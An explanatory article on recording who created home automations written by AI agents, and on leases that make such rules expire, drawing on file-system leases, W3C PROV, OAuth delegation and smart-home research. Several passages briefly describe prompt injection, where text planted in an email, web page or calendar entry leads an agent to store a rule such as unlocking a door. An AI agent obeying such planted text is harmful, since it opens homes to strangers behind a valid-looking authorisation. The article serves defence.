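# Provenance tags, leases and automatic expiry for automations created by AI agents

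## How AI agents come to leave automations behind

A home automation is a stored instruction that makes a device act at a set time or when a condition is met, without a new request. Examples include thermostat programs and lights that come on at dusk, and larger buildings use similar instructions for heating, ventilation and doors. Until recently people wrote all of these instructions, in an app or at a control panel, but AI agents now write them too. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that calls software tools to carry out a request, and sometimes it does this by storing an automation.

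A one-minute conversation with an AI agent can create a rule that may run a heater or a lock for years, and whoever finds the rule later may have no way to work out where it came from. Provenance tags, leases and automatic expiry are controls for this situation. A provenance tag is data attached to an automation that identifies the agent that created it, when it was created, and the person and request behind it. A lease is permission for the automation to run for a fixed term. The lease expires at the end of that term unless someone entitled to renew it has done so.

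### Triggers, conditions and actions

Home platforms build a rule from up to three parts. The trigger is the event that starts the rule, a condition is a restriction the platform checks at that moment, and the action is what the device then does. In one of Google's examples, the trigger, which Google calls a "starter", is 11 pm, and the condition is that someone is home. The actions are to turn off the lights and television, change the temperature to 68 degrees Fahrenheit and announce bedtime over the speakers. A valid Google automation needs at least one starter and one action, but it does not need a condition or an end.

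Many requests leave no rule behind. "Turn on the heater" is a one-off command that the device carries out at once, with nothing to store. A timer acts once, after a delay, and is then gone. A schedule repeats at set times, like an alarm at 7 am on weekdays, and a standing rule acts every time a particular event occurs. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent, built on Samsung's SmartThings platform, that first classifies each instruction as a direct command, a question about a device or a trigger-action rule. It handles commands and questions immediately. Rules accumulate because they stay on the platform and run whenever their conditions are met.

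Google has one option in between. When a user asks for the lights to come on "next time I get home", Google creates an automation and deletes it as soon as it starts, according to its *Supported automation starters, conditions and actions*. The user has to request this with words like "only once" or "the next time". These automations have no expiry date, so one whose trigger never occurs could presumably remain indefinitely.

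### Where rules run

A hub is a small computer in the home that stores rules and sends commands to devices over the local network. Home Assistant, an open-source platform that people run on their own hardware, works this way. Its rules can keep operating local devices when the internet connection fails.

A rule in a vendor cloud is stored on the servers of a platform company or device maker, and its commands reach the house over the internet. Google warns that automations can depend on working internet and Wi-Fi and on services from Google and the device makers. It tells users not to create any that "could result in injury or harm if they fail to start or stop".

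An on-device rule, such as a weekly heating program, is stored in the memory of the thermostat, lock or fan itself. It works without a hub or internet connection, so it can outlast the app and account used to create it. A single household may well have rules in all of these places. Yu and colleagues cite an average of 21 connected devices per US household in 2025.

Agents reach these rule stores through tools, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024, and Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all support it in some form, as Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* reports. An MCP server is a program that sits between the agent and the home platform. It gives the agent a list of tools, such as one that reads a thermostat and one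 that creates an automation. The agent picks a tool and fills in the details, and the server passes the request to the platform and returns the result.

### Assistants that write rules

Gemini for Home, Google's assistant for speakers, displays and cameras, creates automations from plain descriptions. In its Help me create feature, a user types or says what they want, the model drafts the starters, conditions and actions, and the user reviews and saves the draft. Ask Home, the conversational search bar in the Google Home app, can also create automations; Google's *Learn more about Ask Home* gives the example "Turn off all lights whenever we are away." Only adult administrators of a home can use Help me create, but the automations may affect everyone who lives there.

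On 27 May 2026 Google (2026) added camera triggers that the user describes in words, such as "Raccoon near trash bin" or "Car door left open". When the feature arrived in preview, it worked only in the automation editor, and not in Ask Home or Help me create, so a person assembled the rule. The AI model judges each time whether the camera picture fits the description. The rule could therefore start to behave differently after Google changes the model, even if nobody edits it. The trigger can also take a minute or so, and Google advises against relying on it for anything urgent or for security.

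Google next gave other companies' agents access to Google Home. Home MCP, announced on 16 September 2026, is open to any agent that can call MCP tools, including Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and Google's own Antigravity, as Li (2026) reported in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home*. The user has to authorise each agent first, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*. At launch these agents could control devices and read the home's history. GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026) reports that an update now also lets them view, create and update automations, including those a person made in the Google Home app. TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) dates the update to 11 November.

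An agent connected to Google Home can create and disable automations but cannot delete them. Those it disables stay in the app until the user deletes them by hand. Google also blocks agents from security-relevant actions, and Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* notes that these include unlocking connected doors.

Alexa+ has the corresponding central place in Amazon's ecosystem, where stored rules are called routines. Home Assistant leaves more to the owner. It can act as an MCP server, which gives an outside AI, in the cloud or on a computer in the house, the names of the devices and the actions available on them. One suggested use, according to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home*, is a local AI that is good at writing Home Assistant automations. The developers have also added an optional button that asks a model to propose a name, description,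 category and labels when someone saves a rule. These help a later reader see what the rule is for, but not who wanted it.

### The guest room

On Monday 7 December a user tells an agent that their mother is staying until Sunday, and asks it to keep the guest room at 22 °C and unlock the side door when her phone arrives. A single command will not do for the heating, because the household's ordinary schedule turns the guest room down every night. Nor will it do for the door, since the mother will come and go all week. So the agent creates two standing rules:

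- **Heating rule:** whenever the target temperature on the guest-room thermostat differs from 22 °C, set it back to 22 °C.
- **Door rule:** whenever the mother's phone arrives at the house, unlock the side door.

(Google's Home MCP would block the door rule, so the example assumes a platform whose owner has given the agent access to the lock.)

The user mentioned Sunday, but neither rule includes it. The agent could have added a condition that the date be no later than 13 December, and a careful agent might well do so, but both rules are complete and valid without it. A one-time automation like Google's would not help either, because the platform would delete the door rule after the mother's first arrival on Monday and she would be locked out on Tuesday.

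If nobody changes the rules, the empty guest room stays at 22 °C after the mother goes home on Sunday. If the user turns the thermostat down by hand, the heating rule turns it back up, which may annoy someone enough to look for the cause. The door rule gives no such sign, because it does nothing until the phone next comes within range. That might be at Easter, when the mother calls by while the family is out, or after someone has stolen the phone. Both rules are working correctly, but they are no longer needed.

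A rule can also be wrong from the start. The agent might choose the thermostat in another bedroom, or tie the door rule to the user's own phone, and the user could easily miss that a lock opens a little too often. It is hard to say how often this happens in real homes, but *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, gives some idea from simulated ones. It has 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices, and 150 of the tasks require a rule that runs on a schedule or responds to the state of the home. To pass, a rule must fire at the right times, or under exactly the same device states as the reference answer, and it must change the right devices and no others.

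Of the 13 models tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro did best overall. It passed 94 to 95% of the simple commands. On the rules, it passed 70.7% when it got a summary of the whole home and answered in one go, and 64.0% when it had to explore the home with tools, one step at a time, as a working agent would. The top score on rules in the step-by-step setting was only 69.3%, for Qwen3.5-397B. GPT-5.4 dropped from 65.3% in the first setting to 49.3% in the second, and the researchers suggest that small errors build up over several steps.

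The failure rate of three in ten probably overstates the danger, though it is still poor for rules that will run unattended. A malformed rule may never reach the rule store, and missing or malformed fields were the most common kind of error for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model whose failures the researchers broke down by type. The grading also leaves little room for sensible rules that differ from the reference, and newer models than those tested are now available. Users may catch some errors too, because "Help me create" and the agent that Yu and colleagues built both show them a draft before anything takes effect. A user who reads the draft could notice the wrong bedroom, but a missing end date is harder to spot because the draft shows nothing in its place. A rule that does include dates can still run again after it is needed. *SMH-Bench* checks scheduled times in cron, a common notation for recurring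 jobs. Standard cron has no field for the year, so a schedule for 7 to 13 December starts again the following December.

Someone other than the user can also plant text in an email, a web page or a calendar entry, and an agent that reads it may mistake it for the user's instruction and store a rule.

Suppose that in February the user opens an app and finds a rule that unlocks the side door for a certain phone. To decide what to do with it, the user needs to know four things. The first is who made the rule, which a provenance tag records if the agent or the platform attached one. The second is how long the rule should run, which the lease sets. The third is who still wants it, and because only a person can answer that, someone is asked to approve the rule again from time to time. The fourth is where the rule is stored. The door rule might be on a hub and the heating rule in the thermostat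 maker's cloud, so a user who has found one may not have found the other, and needs an inventory, a single list of every automation in every rule store.

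## What a provenance tag records

In a Home Assistant forum thread, *Is it possible to find out who create an automation and when?*, a user describes an old automation that had suddenly become active. The only other administrator in the house denied touching it, so the user uneasily concluded that they must have created it themselves long ago. The best clue anyone could offer was the date on the file that holds all the automations, which shows only when someone last changed any of them.

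A provenance tag would at least have shown who wrote the rule. The tag records how the automation was created, stays with it, and does not change when the automation runs.

A run-time trace, by contrast, records what caused one particular device action. If the side door unlocks at 15:12 on Tuesday, the trace shows that the mother's phone arrived and the door rule fired. The tag, not the trace, records why the house has that rule, but it doesn't record individual events such as Tuesday's unlocking. Someone investigating an open door may need both, using the trace to get from the door to the rule and the tag to get from the rule to a person. Home Assistant's traces and the record of command sources in the building-control protocol BACnet are run-time records.

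An authorization sets what an agent may do. If the household lets its agent control the side-door lock, that permission covers a rule for a stranger's phone as well as one for the mother's. The review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority passed to the agent. A provenance tag belongs with identity binding. It grants no permission, so the agent may have had no right to create a rule even if the rule's tag is complete.

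A free-text description, such as "Unlocks the side door for Mum", explains what the rule is for. A model can write one from the finished rule, but that description can only restate the rule, so if the agent picked the wrong phone, the description will refer to the wrong phone too.

### The record for the side-door rule

The table gives a full tag for the door rule in the guest-room example, with invented names and codes.

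| Field | Question | Value for the side-door rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule identifier | Which automation does this tag belong to? | side-door-01 |
| Requester | Whose request led to the rule? | The user, through their own household account |
| Request | What did that person ask for? | Conversation of 7 December, message 1: "My mother is staying until Sunday. Keep the guest room at 22 °C and unlock the side door when her phone arrives." |
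| Agent identity | Which agent made the rule? | "HouseHelper", connected to the user's account |
| Agent instance and model version | In which session, and with which model? | Session 5c21, model version 2026-11-18 |
| Tool call | What did the agent do to make it? | Second of two calls to "create automation"; trigger: mother's phone arrives; action: unlock side door |
| Time | When? | Monday 7 December 2026, 09:42 |
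| Approver | Who checked the rule before it took effect? | Nobody; the agent saved it without showing a draft |
| Parent rule | Did another automation create this one? | No |
| Content hash | Is this still the same rule? | A 64-character code beginning 7e1b |

The tag has separate fields for the requester and the approver because asking for an outcome is different from checking the rule that produces it. The user asked for an outcome and never saw the rule. Neither field shows the owner, who is responsible for the rule now. Ownership can change, for instance when the user moves out, so it belongs in the inventory and not in the tag, which records how the rule came about.

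The quoted request is probably the most useful field, because it includes the word "Sunday" and the rule does not. Anyone who reads the tag in February can see that the rule has lasted longer than the visit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a design for systems of agents that would also record which parts of an instruction came from the person, which parts the system inferred and which defaults it applied. In the door rule, the user specified the phone and the door, and the agent inferred that the door should unlock on every arrival, at any hour of the night.

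The tag should record the instance as well as the agent because one product can run many conversations. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) treat an instance as roughly one chat session with one user. They point out that instances of the same system can behave differently because of the user's instructions, a malfunction or an attacker. If the session that created the door rule had also read a web page with planted instructions, the owner would want to find every other rule from that session. The owner would also want to find every rule made with a model version that turned out to be faulty, whatever the session.

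The tool-call field shows what the agent sent to the platform. Someone who suspects a mistake can compare it with the request to see whether the agent misunderstood the user, and with the stored rule to see whether the platform changed what the agent sent.

A content hash is a short code that software computes from the text of the rule, and even a one-character change produces a different code. The platform can compute the hash again later, and a mismatch means that the rule has changed since the agent made the tag. A hash can also tie an approval to an exact text. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this for purchases by expressing the user's authorization as a signed mandate and binding it to the contents of the transaction by hash. An approval of the door rule could work the same way, so it would not apply to an edited version. The hash does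 not prove that the tag is genuine, because someone who can alter both the rule and the tag could make them match, so protecting tags from alteration is a separate problem.

### The same record in W3C PROV

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted a standard vocabulary for this kind of record, the PROV data model (*PROV-DM*, edited by Moreau and Missier, 2013). In PROV, an entity is a thing such as a document or a piece of data. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The user and the AI agent are therefore both agents in PROV.

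The core of the door rule's tag comes to five statements:

- `wasGeneratedBy(door rule, tool call)`: the tool call at 09:42 produced the rule.
- `used(tool call, request)`: the agent worked from the user's message.
- `wasAssociatedWith(tool call, AI agent)`: the AI agent made the call.
- `wasAttributedTo(door rule, AI agent)`: the AI agent is the rule's author.
- `actedOnBehalfOf(AI agent, user)`: the AI agent was working for the user.

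W3C's PROV standard defines delegation so that whoever the agent acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. A delegation statement can also name the activity it applies to, which matters in a shared house because an agent that worked for the user at 09:42 may be working for their partner ten minutes later. The model version and hash can be recorded as attributes. PROV has no relation for approval, but a record can include the approval as a separate activity associated with the person who gave it.

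*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, finds that PROV's concepts of using, generating and deriving apply to AI agents unchanged, but that PROV can express triggering, updating and invalidating only in a weaker form than agents require. PROV also has no direct way to express that one piece of content supports or contradicts another. For the door rule, it can record that the agent used the request and produced the rule, but not that the rule leaves out Sunday, so someone still has to compare the two texts to find the omission.

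### What earlier systems recorded

Researchers applied PROV to smart homes years before language models began writing automation rules. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) presented ProvThings, a tracing system for Samsung's SmartThings platform. Home platforms already kept logs, but the logs did not connect events. One platform's log could show that a camera detected motion at 11:13 and that a light came on at 11:14, but not whether the motion triggered the light.

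ProvThings added code to home apps and to the software that represents each device. This code reported commands, events and the data behind them to a central database, so an investigator could work backwards from any action. In one of the team's scenarios, a woman comes home to find her door open and belongings missing. The trace leads from the unlock command to an app called LockItWhenILeave, and then to an instruction the app had fetched from an attacker's website weeks before.

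To test ProvThings, the team wrote apps that carried out 26 kinds of attack. The system recovered every step that two of the authors had identified by reading the code. Across 236 apps with simulated devices, it increased the time between an event and the response by an average of 20.6%, or about 75 milliseconds. In two tests with physical devices, the increases were 5.3% and 4.5%. The increase with simulated devices was 40.4% when ProvThings recorded everything an app did instead of only the steps relevant to security. For a very active home with 500 events a day, the team estimated that ProvThings would need 260 KB of storage a day.

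A tag should add far less overhead than tracing does. ProvThings stored about half a kilobyte for every event, whereas the platform would store the tag above only once, in about a kilobyte. ProvThings also did not record authorship. The agents in its version of PROV were apps and devices, so it could connect the open door to LockItWhenILeave but not to the person who had wanted the app.

Later research has turned to AI agents, though mostly outside the home. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV to cover AI agents, their tool calls, the models they use, and each prompt and response. They applied it to a workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which a language model helps to control a metal 3D printer. Once a programmer adds one line of code above an MCP tool, the system records the inputs and outputs of every call. An MCP server for a home could presumably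 record the tool call, time and model version in much the same way. Recording the person is harder, because the first version of the software recorded only an ID and a name for the agent, and the data model attaches people to whole campaigns of work. That is too coarse for a house where several people use one agent.

### Who the agent was acting for

An agent could write "on behalf of the user" in the tag, but the platform could not check this claim. Chan and colleagues make the same point about an AI system's name, which any attacker can copy into a request. Several proposals would give the platform stronger evidence.

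*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed unique agent identifiers that could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Chan and colleagues extended this to individual instances, giving each an ID made up of a unique code and attributes such as the deployer's name or a record of past incidents. They argue that existing user accounts are not enough, because they separate one user's AI activity from another's but do not separate two sessions by the same user.

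South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, worked out how a person could delegate to an agent in a form that others can check. They built on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a calendar service read someone's bookings from an airline, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about who has logged in. The process has four steps:

1. The user logs in with an identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed digital statement about the user.
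2. The user registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets an ID token of its own.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens and can set limits on the agent's tasks. It should also specify when it expires or how to revoke it.
4. The agent presents the delegation token to a service, such as a home platform, which checks it before giving access.

With these tokens, the platform could fill in the requester and agent fields from evidence it had verified. The delegation token shows that the agent may act for the user, but not that the user asked for this particular rule. An agent that had obeyed an instruction planted in an email would present the same valid token. The quoted request is therefore still necessary, along with some assurance that it came from the user.

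Standards work on the problem is unfinished. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that tokens separately identify the registered application, the person whose authority is in use, and the agent using it. Many systems infer the agent from the application, which fails when several agents share one registration. The proposal is an individual draft without formal standing, and its April version was due to lapse on 1 November 2026. An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), proposed naming the specific agent when the user gives consent, but the IETF's page for that draft now lists it as no longer active.

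In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requested comments on agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should last beyond one task, and how to connect an agent's actions to a human authorization. NIST also wanted to track where an agent's prompts came from. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of them and is still collecting feedback before it drafts a project description, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page. The project would begin with businesses and might later cover individuals' agents.

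Tokens of any form are likely to expire long before the rule does. A rule store that checks a token and then discards it will be left with an anonymous rule, so it has to copy the names from the token into the tag when it saves the rule.

### When one "created by" field is not enough

A single "created by" field works well for a rule that one person writes and nobody changes, but rules made with an agent often have a more complicated history.

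Suppose the user wrote a rule that locks the side door at 11 pm, and the agent later changes the time to midnight for the mother's visit. A single "created by" name would hide either the agent's change or the fact that a person designed the rule. The tag should keep the original entry and add one for every change, with its own requester, agent, tool call, time and hash. PROV treats the new version as a revision of the old one. The platform should also keep the earlier text, because a hash can show that the rule has changed but can't be used to restore the 11 pm version. The tag should also record when a disabled rule is switched back on, which would have helped the puzzled Home Assistant user.

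Sometimes the agent suggests an automation that nobody requested. Selora Homes makes an AI add-on that studies how a household uses Home Assistant and suggests automations. According to Selora Homes' *AI-Generated Automations*, a suggestion runs only after a person clicks "Accept", and it then joins the hand-made rules in a single list. The tag for such a rule should name the agent as author and the person as approver, leave the requester empty, and record the pattern that prompted the suggestion in place of a request. "Created by: user" would overstate what the person did, and "created by: AI" would suggest that nobody had agreed to the rule. Selora shows a summary first and the full trigger, condition and action in a separate view, so it would also help to record which of these the person saw, since someone who read only the summary has checked less.

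A rule can also lead to other rules. For example, a user might ask for an automation that has the agent create a door rule whenever the calendar shows a guest. If the agent later creates a door rule for a plumber without a new request, that rule's tag should record the calendar rule as its parent and, through it, the user as requester and the user's original request. If the tag recorded only "created by: agent", someone could delete the calendar rule and have no way to find the door rules that came from it.

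Agents that pass work to other agents cause the same difficulty. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token cannot link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. Chan and colleagues propose recording which agent instance created which, and Sharma and Shah propose attaching the original objective and the parent agent's authority to every handover. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each step in the chain.

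Copying a rule can produce a false history. In February the user duplicates the door rule and changes the phone to the cleaner's. If the platform copies the tag too, the cleaner's access appears to date from the mother's visit, and if it drops the tag, the new rule has no history. The copy needs its own tag that records who made it, when, and from which rule. A single "created by" field could hold the original author or the copier, but not both. The documentation of prov, a software library for the standard, lists quotation alongside revision as a form of derivation, so a record can distinguish copying from editing. A copied tag's hash would not match the cleaner's rule, because the new phone changes the text, but it would match an exact copy on a second hub, which is one reason to include a rule identifier.

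Two people may also ask the same agent for conflicting settings. For example, the user has asked for 22 °C in the guest room, and their partner, worried about the heating bill, asks for 18 °C. If the agent creates a second rule, the two rules will keep undoing each other. This would look like a malfunction if both were tagged only "Created by: agent". Recording who made each request shows that two people disagree, though they still have to settle the disagreement themselves. If the agent edits the existing rule instead, the rule's history needs to include both requests.

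When two people want the same rule, the tag should list both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that keeps access to a shared agent open while at least one independent line of authorization is still valid. A household could likewise keep the rule for one person after the other no longer wants it.

The quoted request can reveal too much. For example, the user might have told the agent that their mother is coming to recover from an operation, which she has not mentioned to the rest of the family. Anyone who can open the rule could then read about the operation, and perhaps any outside agent connected to the home could too. A bare "created by" field avoids this, but it omits the reason for the rule and the word "Sunday".

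A system can show different people different parts of the tag. Chan and colleagues suggest hiding sensitive attributes from some parties, and think including a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. South and colleagues describe credentials that disclose only the facts a particular exchange requires. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes tokens that can disclose the full chain of parties, part of it or only the current party.

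For the door rule, everyone in the household might see the summary "requested by the user on 7 December for a visit ending on Sunday", while only the user could open the original message. A model would probably write the summary and might get it wrong. If the user later deletes the conversation, nobody will be able to check it against the original message.

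## What a lease is and how long it should last

A provenance tag helps only if someone reads it. Until someone does, the side door will keep opening for the mother's phone, even if she went home long ago. Under a lease, the rule's permission to act expires unless someone renews it, so the rule stops even if nobody checks it.

### Leases on copies of files

The idea comes from research on file systems. A workstation that keeps local copies of files from a shared server can read them quickly, but someone may change a file on the server while the workstation is still using the old copy. Checking with the server before every read would prevent this but lose most of the speed. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the server grant each workstation certain rights over a file for a short, fixed time.

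When a workstation fetches a file, it also gets a lease on the file for, say, 10 seconds. During that time the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can reread its copy without asking. After 10 seconds it has to check with the server again. Someone who wants to install a new version has to wait until each leaseholder has approved the change or its lease has expired.

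The lease guarantees that nobody reads an out-of-date copy, even when machines crash or messages go missing. This works because both sides can tell from a clock when the lease ends, without exchanging another message. If a workstation crashes, the server waits the remaining seconds of the lease before making the change. If the server crashes, it needs a record of only the longest term it had granted. After restarting, it delays all changes for that long so that every old lease has time to end.

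Leases are vulnerable to clock errors. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the workstation may use a copy that the server has already replaced. The opposite errors only create extra traffic.

In a home, the lease covers the rule's permission to act, and the rule store has to check it every time the rule fires. If the user forgets the rule or the agent's maker goes out of business, the rule still expires on time and the door stops opening, because expiry requires no message from anyone. A slow clock is still dangerous, since a hub that is a day behind will keep running the rule for an extra day. The hub should also store the lease's end time, because if it stored only "six days left" and restarted that count after each reboot, the rule could run indefinitely.

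Gray and Cheriton also built a mathematical model of the trade-off between short and long terms, and compared it with a record of file accesses from V, their experimental system. Shorter terms mean more requests for extensions, but longer terms mean that a workstation that has crashed, or no longer uses the file it has a lease on, holds up changes for longer. With a 10-second term, the traffic needed to keep copies consistent fell to 10% of what it was with no lease. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never end, so a longer term could reduce it only slightly further.

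The Andrew file system had tried both extremes. Its prototype checked with the server whenever a program opened a file, which overloaded the server as the system grew. In the later version, workstations used their copies until the server notified them of a change. A workstation that lost contact with the server could keep using old data, so workstations checked in every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. An ordinary home automation works like the later version without the ten-minute check.

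### Other ways for a rule to end

An end date can be written into the rule itself. If the agent adds "only until 13 December" to the heating rule, the rule cannot act after that date, and a user who wants another week has to edit it. With a lease, someone extends the rule's permission to run and the rule stays the same. This difference matters most when nobody knows the end date. A user who asks for the porch light to come on at dusk cannot say when they will stop wanting it, so any end date would be a guess. A four-month lease only sets the date by which someone must decide whether to keep the rule running.

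A timeout usually limits a single operation. It might relock the side door 30 seconds after the door opens, but the rule could still open the door in February. Some timeouts look more like leases. In the Xerox DFS file system, a lock's timeout was the *minimum* time before the server could break the lock. The Internet's domain name system lets computers keep an address for a stated time, but doesn't guarantee that the address will stay the same during that time.

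Revocation ends a permission early, but someone has to remember the rule, find it and get a command through to the rule store. If any of these steps fails, a lease still ends the permission when its term runs out. Households need both, because if someone steals the mother's phone on Wednesday, a lease that runs until Sunday ends too late. Gray and Cheriton described a way to combine the two for system files that many workstations share. The server regularly extends everyone's leases with one broadcast. When it needs to change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the leases on it to expire. A platform could revoke a rule on an unreachable hub in the same way if it renewed the hub's permission for only an hour at a time, within the term that a person had approved. But the mother could then be locked out after an hour without internet.

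Deletion after disuse is based on the assumption that nobody wants a rule that hasn't fired for a long time. It would never remove the heating rule, which fires every night, but it might well remove a rule that closes the water valve when a pipe leaks, which could go years without firing.

### Leases in device standards

Standards for connected devices have used expiring records for years. oneM2M, a partnership of telecommunications standards bodies, publishes an architecture in which platforms store devices, data and rules as "resources". Many resources have an expiration time, after which the hosting platform deletes them. A resource's creator can suggest a time, but the platform treats this as a hint and sets the actual value. If the creator doesn't suggest one, the platform assigns the longest time its policies allow. Anyone with permission to update the resource can ask for a later time.

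This division of roles suits AI agents well, because the agent has read the request and can propose Sunday, while the platform can enforce a maximum term and assign a term to any rule the agent submits without one. Deleting an expired rule suits them less well, because it could also remove the rule's provenance tag. Disabling the rule and keeping its tag would be more useful to someone trying to find out why the heating stopped.

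oneM2M also has a resource for if-then rules, called an action. Extra conditions on the action are separate resources, each with an expiration time of its own. A lease on a household rule should cover the whole rule, because a restriction that expired first could leave the rule with more freedom than before. If the door rule had a condition limiting it to daytime, for example, losing only that condition could let it open the door at night.

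Lightweight M2M (LwM2M), a protocol for managing sensors and other small devices, applies the same idea to a device's registration with a server. According to Nokia's *Registration Parameters*, a registration lasts 86,400 seconds (one day) by default, and the server should remove it if no update arrives in that time. oneM2M's *LWM2M Device and Endpoint Lifecycle* translates this lifetime directly into an expiration time, after which the platform deletes the device's entry and its data containers.

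Devices usually renew these registrations themselves. Pelion's *Updating the device's registration* describes software on the device that sends an update before the registration expires, without prompting from the application. The registration therefore shows that the device is on and connected. It can also lapse while the device is still working, for example when connectivity problems stop the device from sending its update (Pelion, *Deregister your device*).

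Household rules could not use this scheme unchanged. A hub that renewed the door rule every day would keep it in force for years, and a weekend without broadband might end the heating rule while the mother was still there. Gray and Cheriton noticed a similar problem when workstations renew early, since an idle workstation keeps extending leases on files that nobody is reading. Renewing a rule should require some sign that a person still wants it, so it matters how people respond when software keeps asking them.

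### Leases for agents and single commands

Research on AI agents has paid much more attention to granting permissions than to ending them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority, and that those 72 offered ways to grant and check permission but almost none to make it expire.

One recent exception, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), puts the lease on the agent's own access. It proposes that an agent should normally have very little authority and receive more temporarily when a task requires it. The maximum term is 60 minutes divided by a weight that increases with the power of the operation. With the suggested weights, an agent could hold read access for 60 minutes, write access for 20 and administrative access for just under 7. The agent could give up access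 early, and the component that issues credentials would end it when the term ran out, whatever the agent did. The paper includes a short illustrative simulation but no trial with real agents.

Leases like these would give a hijacked agent less time to create rules in a home, but they would not end the rules it had already created. An agent could store the door rule three minutes into a 20-minute lease, and the rule would still be running in February, so the rule needs its own lease.

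Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HearthNet*, built a smart-home system that requires a lease for each command that changes a device. The system has four AI agents. A root agent takes requests from the user and is the only one that can issue leases. Two manager agents each look after some of the devices, and a librarian agent keeps a shared record in Git, a tool that programmers use to store every version of a set of files. Each request goes through four stages:

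1. **Ground:** the agent that receives the request loads the current state of the devices, the household's policy and the latest version of the shared record.
2. **Propose:** the root agent divides the request into tasks, and the managers turn these into device commands without sending them yet.
3. **Verify and grant:** the root agent checks that each command rests on up-to-date information, fits the user's current wishes and complies with the policy. It then issues a lease for each command it approves.
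4. **Execute and record:** the manager sends the command with its lease, and the librarian records the proposal, the decision and the result.

The small program that controls each device rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired, too narrow or out of date. The table lists the seven parts of a lease, with examples for the side-door rule.

| HearthNet's lease for one command | A possible lease for the side-door rule |
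|---|---|
| The manager agent that may act | The rule side-door-01 |
| The device or type of device | The side-door lock |
| The permitted operation and its limits | Unlock, only when the mother's phone arrives |
| The version of the shared record behind the decision | The rule's content hash, beginning 7e1b |
| The version of the policy behind the decision | The household policy in force on 7 December |
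| The expiration time | Midnight at the end of Sunday 13 December |
| A reason in plain words | "Mother staying until Sunday" |

The team ran the system on a Mac mini, two small Intel computers and an Android phone, with about ten devices, including Philips Hue lights, JBL speakers, a camera and an LG television. The language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, ran in the cloud. In the first test, a user said "I'm working from home today" and the agents had to adjust the lights, speaker and television. They succeeded in four of five attempts, typically in 8 seconds, and failed once because the phone agent misidentified an app icon. In the second test, an evening schedule was due to dim lights that the user had recently asked to be bright. The root agent resolved the conflict correctly all five times.

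The third test concerned leases. The team restarted a manager agent, which then tried to repeat a command from before the restart with outdated information and an old lease. The system rejected all five stale commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. The lease check took less than a hundredth of a millisecond in 95% of cases.

Five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%. The small sample matters less than it would for a language model's judgement, because the check only compares stored values and should give the same result every time. The threat model is a more serious limit, because Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but are honest, and they leave compromised agents and deliberate replay attacks to other defences. They also tested only one installation and did not try larger ones.

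HearthNet's leases cover single commands, and the team did not test them on standing rules. Using them that way would take some redesign, as the fourth row of the table shows. HearthNet ties a lease to the state of the home when the root agent approved the command, and rejects the command if the relevant state has changed since. That makes sense for a command that should run within seconds, but a standing rule may last a week, during which the lights, locks and thermostats will change many times. A lease on the door rule should instead depend on the rule's text staying the same, which the content hash can confirm.

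Another option is to keep HearthNet as it is and request a new lease each time a rule fires. The test with the evening schedule worked much like this, since the root agent considered the schedule's proposal and rejected it. For the side door, however, the mother might have to wait several seconds in December while cloud models decided whether to let her in, and their decision could vary from one evening to the next. A lease on the rule needs one decision at the start and a quick check at each arrival.

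### A model for the length of the term

Gray and Cheriton's trade-off between short and long terms also applies to household rules, although here a renewal takes up a person's time instead of a server's. The simple model below weighs the drawbacks of each in minutes of a person's time, or an equivalent amount of trouble. Nobody has tested the model, and its numbers are assumptions.

- **L** is the length of the lease in days.
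- **c** is the cost of one renewal prompt.
- **p** is the chance, at each renewal, that a rule someone still wants lapses unnoticed.
- **w** is the cost of such a lapse.
- **λ** is the daily rate at which needs end. If people want a rule for 400 days on average, λ is 1/400.
- **h** is the harm per day of running a rule that nobody wants any more.

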